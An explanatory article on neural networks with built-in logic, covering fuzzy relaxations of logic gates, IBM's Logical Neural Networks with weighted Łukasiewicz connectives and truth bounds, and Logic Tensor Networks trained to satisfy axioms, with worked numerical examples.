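# Neural networks with built-in logic gates or axioms

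## How logic can be placed inside a neural network

A neural network with built-in logic uses logic gates such as AND and OR, or logical statements written in advance, in its computation or training. Like ordinary neural networks, it still learns from data by gradually adjusting numbers.

Building logic into neural networks is part of neurosymbolic AI, a field that tries to combine neural networks with symbolic logic. Neural networks work well on noisy data such as photographs and speech. Symbolic logic handles such data badly, but people can read its statements, and its conclusions follow strictly from its premises. The idea of combining the two is old. *Illustrating a neural model of logic computations* (2012) recounts how McCulloch and Pitts showed in 1943 that a single model neuron with suitable weights and threshold can act as NOT, AND or OR.

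Researchers usually build logic into a neural network because an ordinary one is hard to explain after training. What it has learned is stored in millions or billions of unlabelled numbers. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed to fully understand how trained networks work, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a substantial shift over the previous year towards work that could benefit safety sooner. Some researchers dispute that ordinary networks are hard to explain. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in ordinary models of up to trillions of parameters.

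### Gates and truth tables

A Boolean function takes inputs that are each 0 (false) or 1 (true) and returns a single 0 or 1. A logic gate is a Boolean function used as a component, with input wires and one output wire. The inputs have a finite number of combinations, so a truth table can define the function completely by listing the output for each. With two inputs, A and B, the table has four rows.

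| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A XOR B | A IMPLIES B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

XOR, the "exclusive or", is true when exactly one input is true. A IMPLIES B is false only when A is true and B is false, so "if it rains, the street is wet" counts as true on every day without rain. Logicians call operations like these connectives.

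A two-input gate outputs 0 or 1 for each of the four rows of its truth table, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible gates. Two of them always return the same value, 0 or 1, whatever the inputs. Four depend on only one input and either pass it on or reverse it. The other ten depend on both inputs: AND, OR, XOR, their negations (NAND, NOR, XNOR), implication in each direction, and the negations of those two implications.

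There are 2^(2^k) Boolean functions of k inputs: 256 for three inputs and 65,536 for four. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) uses only two-input gates, partly because its training method spreads probability over all the candidate gates, and with too many candidates each one's share becomes too small to learn from. Circuits of two-input gates can still compute any Boolean function.

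### Why a hard gate gives training nothing to follow

A neural network turns its input into an output through many simple steps, which are controlled by adjustable numbers called weights. Training compares the output with the right answer and measures the error as one number, the loss. For each weight, calculus gives a slope, which is how fast the loss rises or falls as that weight increases. Together, these slopes form the gradient. Gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Calculating the slope for an early weight involves multiplying the slopes of the steps after it, so a step with zero slope blocks the training signal along every path through it.

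A hard gate is such a step. If an AND gate rounds its inputs at 0.5, it treats inputs of 0.8 and 0.3 as 1 and 0 and returns 0. Raising the second input to 0.31 or even 0.49 leaves the output at 0, but at 0.5 the output jumps to 1. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so gradient descent gets no signal to raise the second input, even when the correct output is 1.

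The choice of gate raises the same difficulty, because a neuron can't change gradually from an AND to an OR. Evolutionary search, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, doesn't need slopes, but Petersen and colleagues note that it becomes infeasible for larger networks.

### Truth values between 0 and 1

The remedy is to let a truth value be any number from 0 to 1 and to replace each gate with a relaxation, a smooth formula that agrees with the gate at 0 and 1 and also has a value in between. Suitable formulas had long existed in fuzzy logic, which deals with vague statements such as "this person is tall".

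A formula for AND must give the same output whatever the order or grouping of its inputs, never lower the output when an input rises, and return the other input when one input is 1. A formula that meets these conditions is called a t-norm. The conditions fix the output whenever either input is exactly 0 or 1, so t-norms differ only when both inputs are strictly between 0 and 1. When both inputs are 0 or 1, every t-norm matches classical logic. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) compares many t-norms, of which three families matter most here.

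| Family | a AND b | With 0.8 and 0.3 | a OR b | With 0.8 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | 0.3 | max(a, b) | 0.8 |
| Product | a × b | 0.24 | a + b − ab | 0.86 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | 0.1 | min(a + b, 1) | 1 |

In the Gödel family, a conjunction is as true as its least true part. The product family treats the two truth values as probabilities of independent events and multiplies them. The Łukasiewicz AND adds up how far each input falls short of 1. For inputs of 0.8 and 0.3, the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.7, so the result is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. In all three families, NOT a is 1 − a, and OR follows from AND by De Morgan's law, under which "A or B" means "not (not A and not B)". For the same inputs, the product family's OR is 1 − (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.86.

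None of the three families preserves all of classical logic. "A and A" should equal A, but when A is 0.8, the product family returns 0.64 and the Łukasiewicz family returns 0.6. The Gödel family correctly returns 0.8, but it also returns 0.8 for "A or not A", which should equal 1. The Łukasiewicz family does return 1 for "A or not A".

For training, the slopes of the formulas matter more than their values. Suppose the loss would fall if "0.8 AND 0.3" had a higher truth value. The Gödel formula has slope 1 for the smaller input and 0 for the larger, so the whole correction goes to the 0.3. With the product formula, each input's slope is the value of the other input, which gives 0.3 for the first and 0.8 for the second. The Łukasiewicz formula has slope 1 for both. But if the first input were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the inputs would sum to 0.9, and the Łukasiewicz AND would return 0 with both slopes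 also 0, so gradient descent could not correct the false conjunction.

That flat region covers half of all possible input pairs. The thesis *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) illustrates the harm with a small formula, "(A and B) or (C and not A)". With Łukasiewicz connectives, gradient descent reached the best possible truth value from about 83.5% of random starting points.

The other families also have faults. Van Krieken and colleagues found the Gödel formulas effective but brittle, because the correction to each input is all-or-nothing. The product AND has its weakest slopes when both inputs are near 0, which is when the conjunction most needs correcting, though the product OR behaves sensibly. In their experiments, the largest gains came from mixed sets of formulas that no longer obey the usual logical laws. This is a problem for anyone who wants the trained network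 to be logic in the strict sense, because the best formulas for learning may not be the best for reasoning.

The product family has one great convenience: a single rule extends it to all 16 gates. Treat a and b as independent probabilities, work out how likely each row of the truth table is, and add up the rows in which the gate returns 1. With 0.8 and 0.3 the rows 00, 01, 10 and 11 have probabilities 0.14, 0.06, 0.56 and 0.24. XOR returns 1 in the middle two, so its value is 0.62. Petersen and colleagues use these relaxations:

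| Gate | Output for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Product relaxation | With a = 0.8, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always false | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A AND B | 0 0 0 1 | ab | 0.24 |
| A and not B | 0 0 1 0 | a − ab | 0.56 |
| A | 0 0 1 1 | a | 0.8 |
| B and not A | 0 1 0 0 | b − ab | 0.06 |
| B | 0 1 0 1 | b | 0.3 |
| A XOR B | 0 1 1 0 | a + b − 2ab | 0.62 |
| A OR B | 0 1 1 1 | a + b − ab | 0.86 |
| A NOR B | 1 0 0 0 | 1 − a − b + ab | 0.14 |
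| A XNOR B | 1 0 0 1 | 1 − a − b + 2ab | 0.38 |
| NOT B | 1 0 1 0 | 1 − b | 0.7 |
| B IMPLIES A | 1 0 1 1 | 1 − b + ab | 0.94 |
| NOT A | 1 1 0 0 | 1 − a | 0.2 |
| A IMPLIES B | 1 1 0 1 | 1 − a + ab | 0.44 |
| A NAND B | 1 1 1 0 | 1 − ab | 0.76 |
| Always true | 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 |

To run a network trained on values between 0 and 1 as a logic circuit, its makers have to replace every neuron with a single gate and every value with 0 or 1. This step, called discretisation, can reduce the network's accuracy. Suppose a neuron has settled on a blend of 60% AND and 40% OR. During training, it returned 0.4 for the inputs 1 and 0. As a plain AND gate it returns 0, but the neurons after it were trained to work with 0.4. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the discretisation gap. It stays small if nearly every neuron is close to a single gate before the switch. Petersen and colleagues measured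 a gap of less than 0.1% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

### Inside the network or beside it

*A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (Chen, 2025) distinguishes two broad approaches, integrative and hybrid. In the integrative approach, logical reasoning happens inside the neural network, through gates or axioms that take part in training. In the hybrid approach, a neural network passes a formal problem to a separate symbolic solver or proof checker. For example, a language model might translate "Sam owns a cow" and "if Sam owns a cow, Sam is a farmer" into a solver's notation. The solver then derives that Sam is a farmer, using fixed rules that are not learned in training.

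To be trainable, an integrative network needs adjustable weights as well as relaxed logic. The product AND is a fixed formula with no adjustable parameters, so the weights have to be somewhere else. The main designs differ in where they put them, and a single rule, "every smoker's friend smokes", is enough to show the difference.

One way is to fix the rules and learn their weights. *Logical Neural Networks* (Riegel, Gray and colleagues at IBM, 2020) builds one neuron for every connective in every formula and one for every distinct proposition. The smoking rule becomes an AND neuron ("x smokes, and x and y are friends") that feeds an IMPLIES neuron. The wiring copies the formula and stays fixed, while training adjusts how much each condition counts, mostly through a weighted version of the Łukasiewicz connectives.

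Another method is to train networks to satisfy axioms, which are logical statements given in advance. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach. For example, an ordinary neural network takes a description of a person and returns the truth value of "this person smokes". The product connectives combine such values into a truth value for the whole rule across all pairs of people, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise that value. Chen counts this design as integrative, though it fits the label least well, because the part that recognises smokers is still an ordinary network, as opaque as any other, and the axiom only scores its outputs.

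The remaining way is to supply no rule and let training choose the gates. Petersen and colleagues start every neuron as a blend of all 16 gates and let gradient descent shift the blend towards one of them. The network is trained on columns of 0s and 1s about many people, together with the right answers. If the smoking rule helps to predict those answers, some combination of gates may come to express it, even if nobody knew the rule beforehand. However, the gates have no assigned meanings, unlike the neurons in IBM's design, which each have one from the start.

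Chen's own model is a gate-choosing network. Every formula in the table of 16 is a weighted sum of a, b, ab and a constant, so each neuron needs only four weights instead of sixteen. The model is called the Logic Neural Network and is easily confused with IBM's Logical Neural Network, since both papers shorten the name to LNN. The two have little in common beyond matching neurons to gates, because IBM's model needs its formulas in advance, while Chen's has none until training ends.

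The confusion is older than Chen's paper. *Neurosymbolic AI and its Taxonomy* (Gibaut, Grassiotto and colleagues, 2023) already lists IBM's design as "Logic Neural Networks". *A Logical Neural Network Structure With More Direct Mapping From Logical Relations* (2021) uses the abbreviation LNN for a third, unrelated model, in which neurons stand for things and the links between them for logical relations. From here on, LNN means IBM's Logical Neural Network, LTN means the Logic Tensor Network, "logic gate network" means the kind Petersen and colleagues introduced, and Chen's variant is called Chen's network.

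## Networks whose neurons are the connectives of rules written in advance

IBM's LNN has one neuron for each proposition and each connective in its rules. When two rules contain the same proposition, they share its neuron, so a conclusion drawn from one rule can serve as a premise for the other.

Riegel (2021) argues in *Neural=Symbolic* that the network and the set of formulas are one model written in two ways. An LNN therefore has a single representation, whereas many neurosymbolic systems pair readable rules with an opaque network. Every neuron stands for a statement that a person can look up, and every answer comes with the inferences that led to it. An LNN has no fixed output, so users can fill in whichever statements they know and read off any of the others. The designers also claim that, given inputs of exactly 0 and 1, an LNN can carry out classical logic exactly, while other trainable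 designs only approximate it.

The AND neuron of McCulloch and Pitts fires when two inputs of 0 or 1 add up to more than 1.5. According to Riegel, neurons lost their link to logic when researchers replaced that hard threshold with a smooth curve to train networks by gradient descent. In the 1990s, Towell and Shavlik converted written rules into ordinary networks and trained those, but Riegel and colleagues point out that the neurons may no longer behave as gates after training. The main novelty of the logical neural network (LNN) is a way to keep each neuron behaving as its connective while its weights change.

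### Weighted connectives

The LNN's AND is a Łukasiewicz AND with adjustable numbers. Each input's shortfall now has a weight w, and the formula subtracts the weighted shortfalls from a bias β instead of from 1:

AND = f(β − Σ w(1 − x))

Here Σ is the sum over all the inputs x, and in the simplest version f limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. With β and both weights at 1, inputs of 0.8 and 0.3 give 0.1, as before. Lowering the second weight to 0.5 raises the result to 1 − 0.2 − 0.35 = 0.45. If the second weight is 0, the second input has no influence and the neuron returns the first input, 0.8.

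The weighted OR follows from AND by De Morgan's law:

OR = f(1 − β + Σ wx)

With β = 1 and weights of 1 and 0.5, the same two inputs give 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95. The network treats "A implies B" as "not A, or B", so IMPLIES is f(1 − β + w(1 − a) + v·b), where w and v are the weights of A and B.

The bias β sets how hard the connective is to satisfy. Raising β from 1 to 2 in a two-input AND with weights of 1 changes the formula to f(x + y), which is the Łukasiewicz OR. A neuron labeled AND can therefore become an OR during training unless something prevents it.

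### Lower and upper bounds

An LNN stores two numbers for every statement, a lower and an upper bound on its truth value. If nothing is known about a statement, its bounds are 0 and 1. This lets the network distinguish "unknown" from "half true", and it avoids the assumption, common in databases, that whatever is not on record is false.

A threshold α, somewhere above 0.5 and at most 1, fixes how close to 1 counts as true. Anything at or below 1 − α counts as false. The bounds then put a statement in one of four main states:

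| State | Lower bound | Upper bound | Example with α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | at most 1 − α | at least α | 0 and 1 |
| True | at least α | at least α | 0.85 and 1 |
| False | at most 1 − α | at most 1 − α | 0 and 0.15 |
| Contradictory | above the upper bound | below the lower bound | 0.95 and 0.1 |

Some pairs fall between these states. Bounds of 0.65 and 1, for instance, mean "more true than not".

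Riegel and colleagues give a variant of the LNN that computes bounds on probabilities, although truth values in fuzzy logic are not probabilities in general. The variant uses one formula for the lower bound and another for the upper. If A has probability 0.8, B has probability 0.3, and their relationship is unknown, then "A and B" has a probability of at least 0.1 (the Łukasiewicz value) and at most 0.3 (the Gödel value). The product value, 0.24, assumes that A and B are independent.

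### Reasoning upwards and downwards

A logical neural network (LNN) alternates between upward and downward passes, whereas an ordinary network computes only from input to output. The upward pass computes bounds on each formula's truth value from the bounds on its parts. The downward pass uses what is already known about a formula to infer bounds on its parts. The network needs the downward pass for modus ponens, the step that concludes "B" from "A" and "A implies B", because B is an input of the IMPLIES neuron.

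Suppose an LNN holds two rules, with every weight and bias set to 1 and α at 0.8:

- Rule 1: if Sam smokes, and Sam and Kim are friends, then Kim smokes. Its bounds are 1 and 1.
- Rule 2: if Kim smokes, then Kim coughs. Its bounds are 0.9 and 1, because it is slightly doubtful.

Sam certainly smokes, and the friendship has bounds of 0.95 and 1. Nothing is known about Kim.

In the upward pass, the AND neuron's lower bound becomes 1 − 0 − 0.05 = 0.95. Rule 1's IMPLIES neuron computes bounds of 0 and 1, since it is unknown whether Kim smokes. The network always keeps the tighter bounds, so the rule's bounds stay at 1 and 1.

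The downward pass then applies modus ponens. The truth value of "A implies B" is 1 − a + b, capped at 1. If the rule's truth value is at least r, then b must be at least a + r − 1, which is the Łukasiewicz AND of the premise and the rule. So Kim smokes to a degree of at least 0.95 + 1 − 1 = 0.95. Rule 2 shares the neuron for Kim's smoking, so by the same formula Kim coughs to a degree of at least 0.95 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.85.

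| Neuron | At the start | After the upward pass | After the downward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam smokes | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Sam and Kim are friends | 0.95 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 |
| AND | 0 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 |
| Rule 1 (IMPLIES) | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Kim smokes | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 |
| Rule 2 (IMPLIES) | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Kim coughs | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |

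Another round changes nothing, so inference stops. If the downward pass had visited rule 2 before rule 1, the conclusion about the cough would have needed one more round.

Inference also runs backwards in the same network. Suppose that Kim definitely doesn't cough and nobody knows whether Sam smokes. By rule 2, "Kim smokes" is at most 0.1 true. By rule 1, so is the conjunction "Sam smokes, and they are friends". The friendship is at least 0.95 true, so "Sam smokes" is at most 0.15 true, which counts as false.

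Bounds can only tighten, so they never oscillate. Riegel and colleagues prove that for propositions like these, the bounds settle in finite time. For rules about "everyone" or "someone", each neuron has a table with a row for every person or pair, and each row works as a separate proposition. The proof doesn't extend to this case, because some sets of rules could keep producing new rows forever.

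The method is sound, meaning that it derives only what follows from the rules. It is not complete, as Riegel acknowledges, because it doesn't track how truth values depend on each other. For example, when A is unknown, so is "not A", so the OR neuron adds two lower bounds of 0 and returns "unknown" for "A or not A", which is always true. Riegel and two colleagues had shown that complete procedures for such logics exist, but passing bounds between neurons takes less computation and runs on standard deep-learning software.

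### Training without breaking the gates

Now suppose that Sam smokes, Sam and Kim are friends, and Kim doesn't cough. Kim's smoking gets a lower bound of 0.95 from rule 1 and an upper bound of 0.1 from rule 2, which is a contradiction. The LNN's training adds a contradiction loss to the usual measure of prediction error. This loss is the amount by which the lower bound exceeds the upper one, summed over all neurons. Kim's smoking contributes 0.85. Gradient descent can reduce this loss without labelled examples, by lowering the weight of a condition or by loosening the bounds on a rule or a fact.

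Developers can also use the contradiction loss to impose requirements. They add a formula that becomes contradictory whenever the network behaves in an unwanted way and freeze its weights so training can't disable the formula.

The weights themselves need some control, as the change from AND to OR showed. Even the plain weights of 1 are not quite good enough. With α = 0.9, two inputs of 0.9 both count as true, but their AND is 0.8, which does not. Riegel and colleagues therefore impose two constraints on every OR neuron:

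- One true input must be enough, even if all the others are 0: 1 − β + αw ≥ α, for each weight w.
- If all inputs are false, the output must be false: 1 − β + (1 − α)Σw ≤ 1 − α.

De Morgan's law turns these into matching constraints for AND.

The constraints have a price, which a little algebra brings out. Call the smallest weight m and the number of inputs n. The first constraint requires β to be at most 1 − α + αm. The second requires β to be at least α + (1 − α)Σw, and since no weight is below m, that is at least α + n(1 − α)m. A suitable β exists only if the lower limit doesn't exceed the upper one:

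α + n(1 − α)m ≤ 1 − α + αm

which rearranges to

2α − 1 ≤ m((n + 1)α − n)

Since α is above 0.5, the left side is positive. The right side must be positive too, so α must exceed n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two inputs. At α = 0.9, the smallest possible weight for two inputs is 0.8/0.7, or 8/7, and if both weights have that value, β must be about 1.13. At the same α, eight inputs need weights of at least 8, and no weights work for nine inputs. A knowledge base with long rules therefore needs α close to 1, which means that only truth values close to 1 count as true.

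Strict constraints also keep every weight in an LNN above 0, so the network can never drop an irrelevant condition from a rule. One remedy is to give each weight a slack variable, an extra number that lets the weight break its constraint, and to penalise the product of weight and slack. Training then tends to push one of the two to 0, so either the condition disappears or the gate stays strict.

Riegel and colleagues prefer to change f instead. Their tailored activation is made of straight segments whose corners move with the weights. For an OR with α = 0.9 and two weights of 1, the weighted sum of the inputs runs from 0 to 2. Two barely false inputs add up to 0.2, where f is 0.1. A single barely true input gives 0.9, where f is also 0.9. The gate is correct by construction, and the weights can fall to 0. For α below 1, f also slopes upwards everywhere, which avoids the flat stretches where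 Łukasiewicz formulas give no training signal.

But the guarantee holds only when the weights are equal. With weights of 1 and 0.2, an OR returns about 0.18 when its first input is fully false and its second is fully true, and that value counts as neither true nor false. The justification in the paper's appendix is that an input with a low weight should have little influence. That is reasonable, but such a neuron is no longer strictly an OR. The tailored activation also keeps the limit of n/(n + 1) for gates with equal weights.

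Within these limits, the choice of α determines whether training preserves the rules or changes them to fit the data. At α = 1, the curve is flat in its true and false regions, and the rules stay as written. When α is near its minimum, the slopes are steep and the weights change quickly to fit the data, which suits machine-generated rules that may be wrong.

### The tests of 2020

Riegel and colleagues tried the design on three problems and called the experiments preliminary.

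The first was a standard toy problem about smokers and friends, with eight people, some facts about who smokes, who has cancer and who is friends with whom, and five plausible rules. The researchers added three more rules that another program had extracted from the same data. They counted 121 contradictions among the eight rules, 117 of which came from two of the added rules. After 100 rounds of training, none remained. Training had lowered the confidence assigned to the rules. For example, "a smoker's friend smokes" ended with a lower bound of about 0.65, whereas an LTN had rated it 0.96 satisfied.

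Setting bounds of 0 and 1 on everything would remove the contradictions, so the loss also rewarded tight bounds and closeness to the original facts. The test doesn't show that the weights are useful. They all ended between 0.96 and 1, and the runs that trained them finished with a slightly higher loss than the runs that adjusted only the bounds (0.461 against 0.429 with eight rules).

The second test measured reasoning at a larger scale, using the Lehigh University Benchmark (LUBM), an artificial database about a university with 14 standard queries. The researchers turned its rules into a network of 257 neurons and loaded 102,707 facts. After three or four rounds of inference, the network found every correct answer to all 14 queries and returned no wrong ones. The commercial reasoner Stardog did equally well, while Virtuoso and Blazegraph found 72% and 78% of the answers on average. The researchers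 then added a false rule that people receive their degrees from persons rather than universities. Conventional reasoners typically stop at such an inconsistency. The LNN's bounds crossed at the faulty rule, and after the researchers reduced the rule's weight, the network again answered every query correctly. The researchers tested only this one simple error.

The third test was theorem proving, using problems from a public library of over 22,000. The researchers took the 937 common-sense problems in a suitable format and removed all that involve equality or functions, such as "the mother of x", because the LNN could handle neither. That left 25, all at the lowest difficulty level according to the paper. The LNN proved all of them within seconds. The result confirms that the network can do classical deduction, but 25 easy problems are weak evidence of how it compares with a dedicated theorem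 prover.

Apart from the planted error, the rules in the university and theorem-proving tests were correct and complete from the start, and the network had almost nothing to learn.

### Who writes the rules

The main objection to LNNs is that somebody has to supply the formulas. This takes little work where experts have already written them down, as in a university's data model. Elsewhere, LNNs face the same problem as the expert systems of early AI, whose builders had to extract everything a specialist knew and write it as rules by hand.

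IBM responded by letting the network learn the rules from templates. A template fixes the shape of a rule and leaves slots for its conditions. Each slot starts as a weighted mixture of all the candidate conditions, and training drives most of the weights to 0. *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* (Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) developed this method for rules with variables. It also simplified training. Any set of weights that satisfies the constraints is a combination of certain corner points and directions, which can be calculated beforehand. The network learns the combination instead of the weights, so ordinary gradient descent can never violate the constraints.

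The clearest example is an agent that has to reach a target on a grid without hitting obstacles. The template for "go south" was "P and Q", where P could be any of eight statements about neighbouring obstacles and Q any of eight about the direction of the target. Training on as few as 20 small grids produced rules that worked almost perfectly, even on test grids with four times as many obstacles. For each of P and Q, exactly one statement had a weight above 0, so the learned rule was to go south if the target lies south and no obstacle is directly to the south. A rival method that used the parameter-free product AND needed many more grids.

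Sen and colleagues also used the network to fill in missing facts in four databases. The usual score, the mean reciprocal rank, is 100 if the correct answer always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. On a small database of family relations, the LNN scored 81.9, against 70.3 for the best earlier rule-based method. On the largest, with 272,115 general-knowledge facts, it scored 30.7 against 28.8. The learned rules are easy to read, so a reader can quickly see that they are useful guesses rather than truths. One infers the language a person speaks from the language of their country, and another infers where a celebrity married from where their friends did.

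However, the constrained AND contributed little to these scores. For this task, the researchers treated every chain of relations as a single ready-made condition and used one neuron to weigh the chains against each other. The neuron's only constraint was that its weights could not be negative.

Templates leave the rule writer less to do, but a person still decides which statements exist and what shape a rule may take. The grid template allows only 8 × 8 = 64 rules with one condition per slot, which is few enough to test one by one. *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (2023) lists LNN rule learning among the methods that depend on templates and contrasts it with work that extracts templates from patterns in the data.

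An outside group met the same limits when it used LNNs to control heating and cooling in simulated buildings (Graf and Emami, 2024, *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks*). One template was "if it is hot and Fake, turn on the air conditioning", where Fake was a statement with random truth values. Training reduced Fake's weight to 0, which left "if it is hot, turn on the air conditioning". Training also reduced a larger template with two fake statements to "if it is hot and power is cheap". But the researchers had to define by hand what "hot" meant in terms of the simulator's temperatures, and they warn that the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of conditions. They suggest that large language models could propose candidate rules for an LNN to test and refine.

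### What a weight tells the reader

In Graf and Emami's experiments, the weights almost always ended at 0 or 1. A rule with such weights can be read as an ordinary sentence containing only the conditions with weight 1. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) restates the underlying theorem that a neuron computes exactly a Łukasiewicz AND or OR if all its weights are 1, or −1 for negated inputs, and its bias has the matching value.

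Graf and Emami caution that their weights may have come out clean because of how the experiments were set up. In one experiment, the training data covered every combination of true and false without noise, and in both experiments the best rule was a plain logical sentence. They expect that fractional weights could be the best solution to other problems, and they leave open what happens with noisy and incomplete data.

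A fractional weight is harder to interpret. Take an AND with β = 1 and weights of 1 and 0.4. If the first condition holds and the second fails completely, the output is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Here the 0.4 is the amount by which the output drops when the second condition fails. It is not a probability or a share of the total importance, and Riegel and colleagues stress that the weights need not add up to 1. The effect of a weight also depends on the bias. If β were 1.4, the same failure would leave the output at 1 as long as the first condition was fully true. A reader can compare weights within one neuron, where failing a condition with weight 0.4 lowers the output less than failing one with weight 1. To tell whether the rule still counts as true, the reader also needs β and α.

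Such a neuron still has an exact formula, but not one in everyday language. A whole-number weight is easy to express in logic, since a weight of 3 is the same as writing the condition three times. Fractional weights need additional connectives that multiply a truth value by a fixed number, and *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) shows that networks with arbitrary real weights correspond to a logic extended in this way. The formula for the neuron above would include "0.4 times as true as", which is precise, but an expert would be unlikely to recognise or dispute such a rule.

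### The method since 2021

IBM researchers later used LNNs in systems for linking names to database entries and for answering questions. The company published the code in November 2021, but development soon slowed. In January 2025, RepositoryStats' *IBM / LNN* showed 109 recorded changes, the latest about a year old, and 244 users who had bookmarked the project. *Neural Reasoning Networks* (Carrow and Erwin, 2025) presented a later IBM design for interpretable networks.

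IBM still had installation instructions for the LNN library online in April 2026. In February, ColtonPayne (2026), in *Add LNNClassifier for IBM LNN integration*, had proposed connecting the library to PyReason, a separate program that applies rules across large graphs. The LNN would reason about individual entities, PyReason would spread the conclusions through the graph, and the results would return to the LNN as tighter bounds. The proposal was still awaiting a decision in May. The LNN remains a standard reference in the research literature, and *Predicate Neuron* (2026) names it among the field's prominent works.

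## Networks trained to satisfy a set of axioms

An LTN is trained to satisfy its axioms, whereas an LNN's formulas determine its wiring. Training data also become axioms in an LTN. For example, a photograph labelled "cat" becomes the formula "photo 1 shows a cat", alongside general knowledge such as "no cat is a dog".

LTNs are appealing because they are general. Most machine-learning tasks need their own loss function, but the user of an LTN changes only the axioms. Badreddine and colleagues use one language for classification, regression and clustering. Their clustering axioms, for example, require that every point belongs to a cluster, no cluster is empty, close points share a cluster and distant points don't. The language is full first-order logic, with "for every", "there is", relations between several objects, and functions such as "the mother of x", which IBM's LNN could not handle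 in 2020.

The best evidence for Logic Tensor Networks (LTNs) comes from adding handwritten digits. In training, the network is given pairs of images and the sum of the two digits, but no labels for the individual digits. An ordinary network has to learn from examples how the sums relate to the images. An LTN is given the axiom that there are two digits that add up to the sum, and that the first image shows one and the second image shows the other.

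| Task | Training examples | Ordinary network | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers | 30,000 | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| One-digit numbers | 3,000 | 70.6% | 93.5% |
| Two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 47.2% | 95.4% |
| Two-digit numbers | 1,500 | 2.1% | 88.2% |

These are averages over the best 10 of 15 runs, because about one LTN run in five got stuck at the start. The comparison also reflects the benefit of built-in knowledge of addition more than the benefit of LTNs in particular. DeepProbLog, which applies probabilistic logic to a network's outputs, uses the same knowledge and scored within 1.5 percentage points of the LTN on all four tasks.

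### Grounding

Grounding links the symbols in formulas to the numbers that networks compute with. Badreddine and colleagues call the resulting language Real Logic because every object in it consists of real numbers.

| Symbol | Example | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Kim | A list of numbers that describes Kim |
| Variable | x | The list of all the people in the data |
| Function | age(x) | A calculation that returns a number |
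| Predicate | smokes(x) | A neural network that returns a truth value |

A constant may be represented by an image's pixels or a person's measurements. If there are no measurements, training can find the numbers instead. In an experiment with 14 smokers and non-smokers, each person was initially represented by five random numbers, which training adjusted until they fitted the facts and rules.

The variable is the part of a Logic Tensor Network (LTN) that differs most from textbook logic. In an LTN, "for every x" covers only the people on the list, rather than anyone who might exist, so an axiom is true or false of a particular set of data.

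### "For every" as an average

In classical logic, a single exception makes a "for every" statement false. Real data are full of exceptions, so an LTN takes a kind of average. If the statement has truth values a₁ to aₙ for the n objects, then

for every = 1 − ( (1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)^p )^(1/p)

The term 1 − aᵢ is the error, or how far an object falls short of full truth. The formula raises each error to the power p, averages the results, takes the p-th root and subtracts it from 1. Suppose the truth values are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, so the errors are 0, 0.1 and 0.8. With p = 1, the average error is 0.3 and the statement's truth value is 0.70. With p = 2, the squared errors are 0, 0.01 and 0.64. Their average is about 0.217, its square root is about 0.47, and the truth value is about 0.53. A higher p gives the largest error more weight. With p = 6 the truth value is about 0.33, and as p grows it approaches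 0.2, the smallest of the three values.

The formula for "there is" instead averages the p-th powers of the truth values themselves, so a higher p gives the largest value more weight. At p = 1 this formula and the one for "for all" are both the plain average, so "everyone smokes" and "someone smokes" get the same truth value. Badreddine and colleagues still begin training with p = 1 for "there is" and raise it to 6 later, because with a high p from the start, training reinforces whichever random guess is highest.

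Averaging can give a high truth value to a rule that fails in every case where its premise holds. For example, 100 people form 10,000 ordered pairs. If only 200 of those pairs are friends, "Every smoker's friend smokes" is automatically true of the other 9,800, because its premise is false. Even if the rule fails completely for all 200 pairs of friends, its truth value at p = 1 is 0.98. Real Logic's guarded quantifier avoids this by averaging only over objects that meet a stated condition. "For every pair of friends, if one smokes, so does the other" would then score 0.

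### One axiom from data to gradient

Suppose the data contain three pairs of people. Sam is friends with Kim and Lee, but Kim and Lee are not friends. The truth values for friendship are fixed at 0 or 1, and a neural network assigns smoking a truth value of 1.0 for Sam, 0.2 for Kim and 0.9 for Lee. The product formula for "A implies B" is 1 − a + ab, where a and b are the truth values of A and B.

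| Pair | Premise: x smokes and x, y are friends | Conclusion: y smokes | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam, Kim | 1.0 × 1 = 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sam, Lee | 1.0 × 1 = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Kim, Lee | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

These are the same three values as before, so at p = 2 the rule is about 0.53 true. The LTN averages the truth values of all the axioms with the same formula to get their overall satisfaction, and the loss is 1 minus that. If this rule were the only axiom, the loss would be about 0.47.

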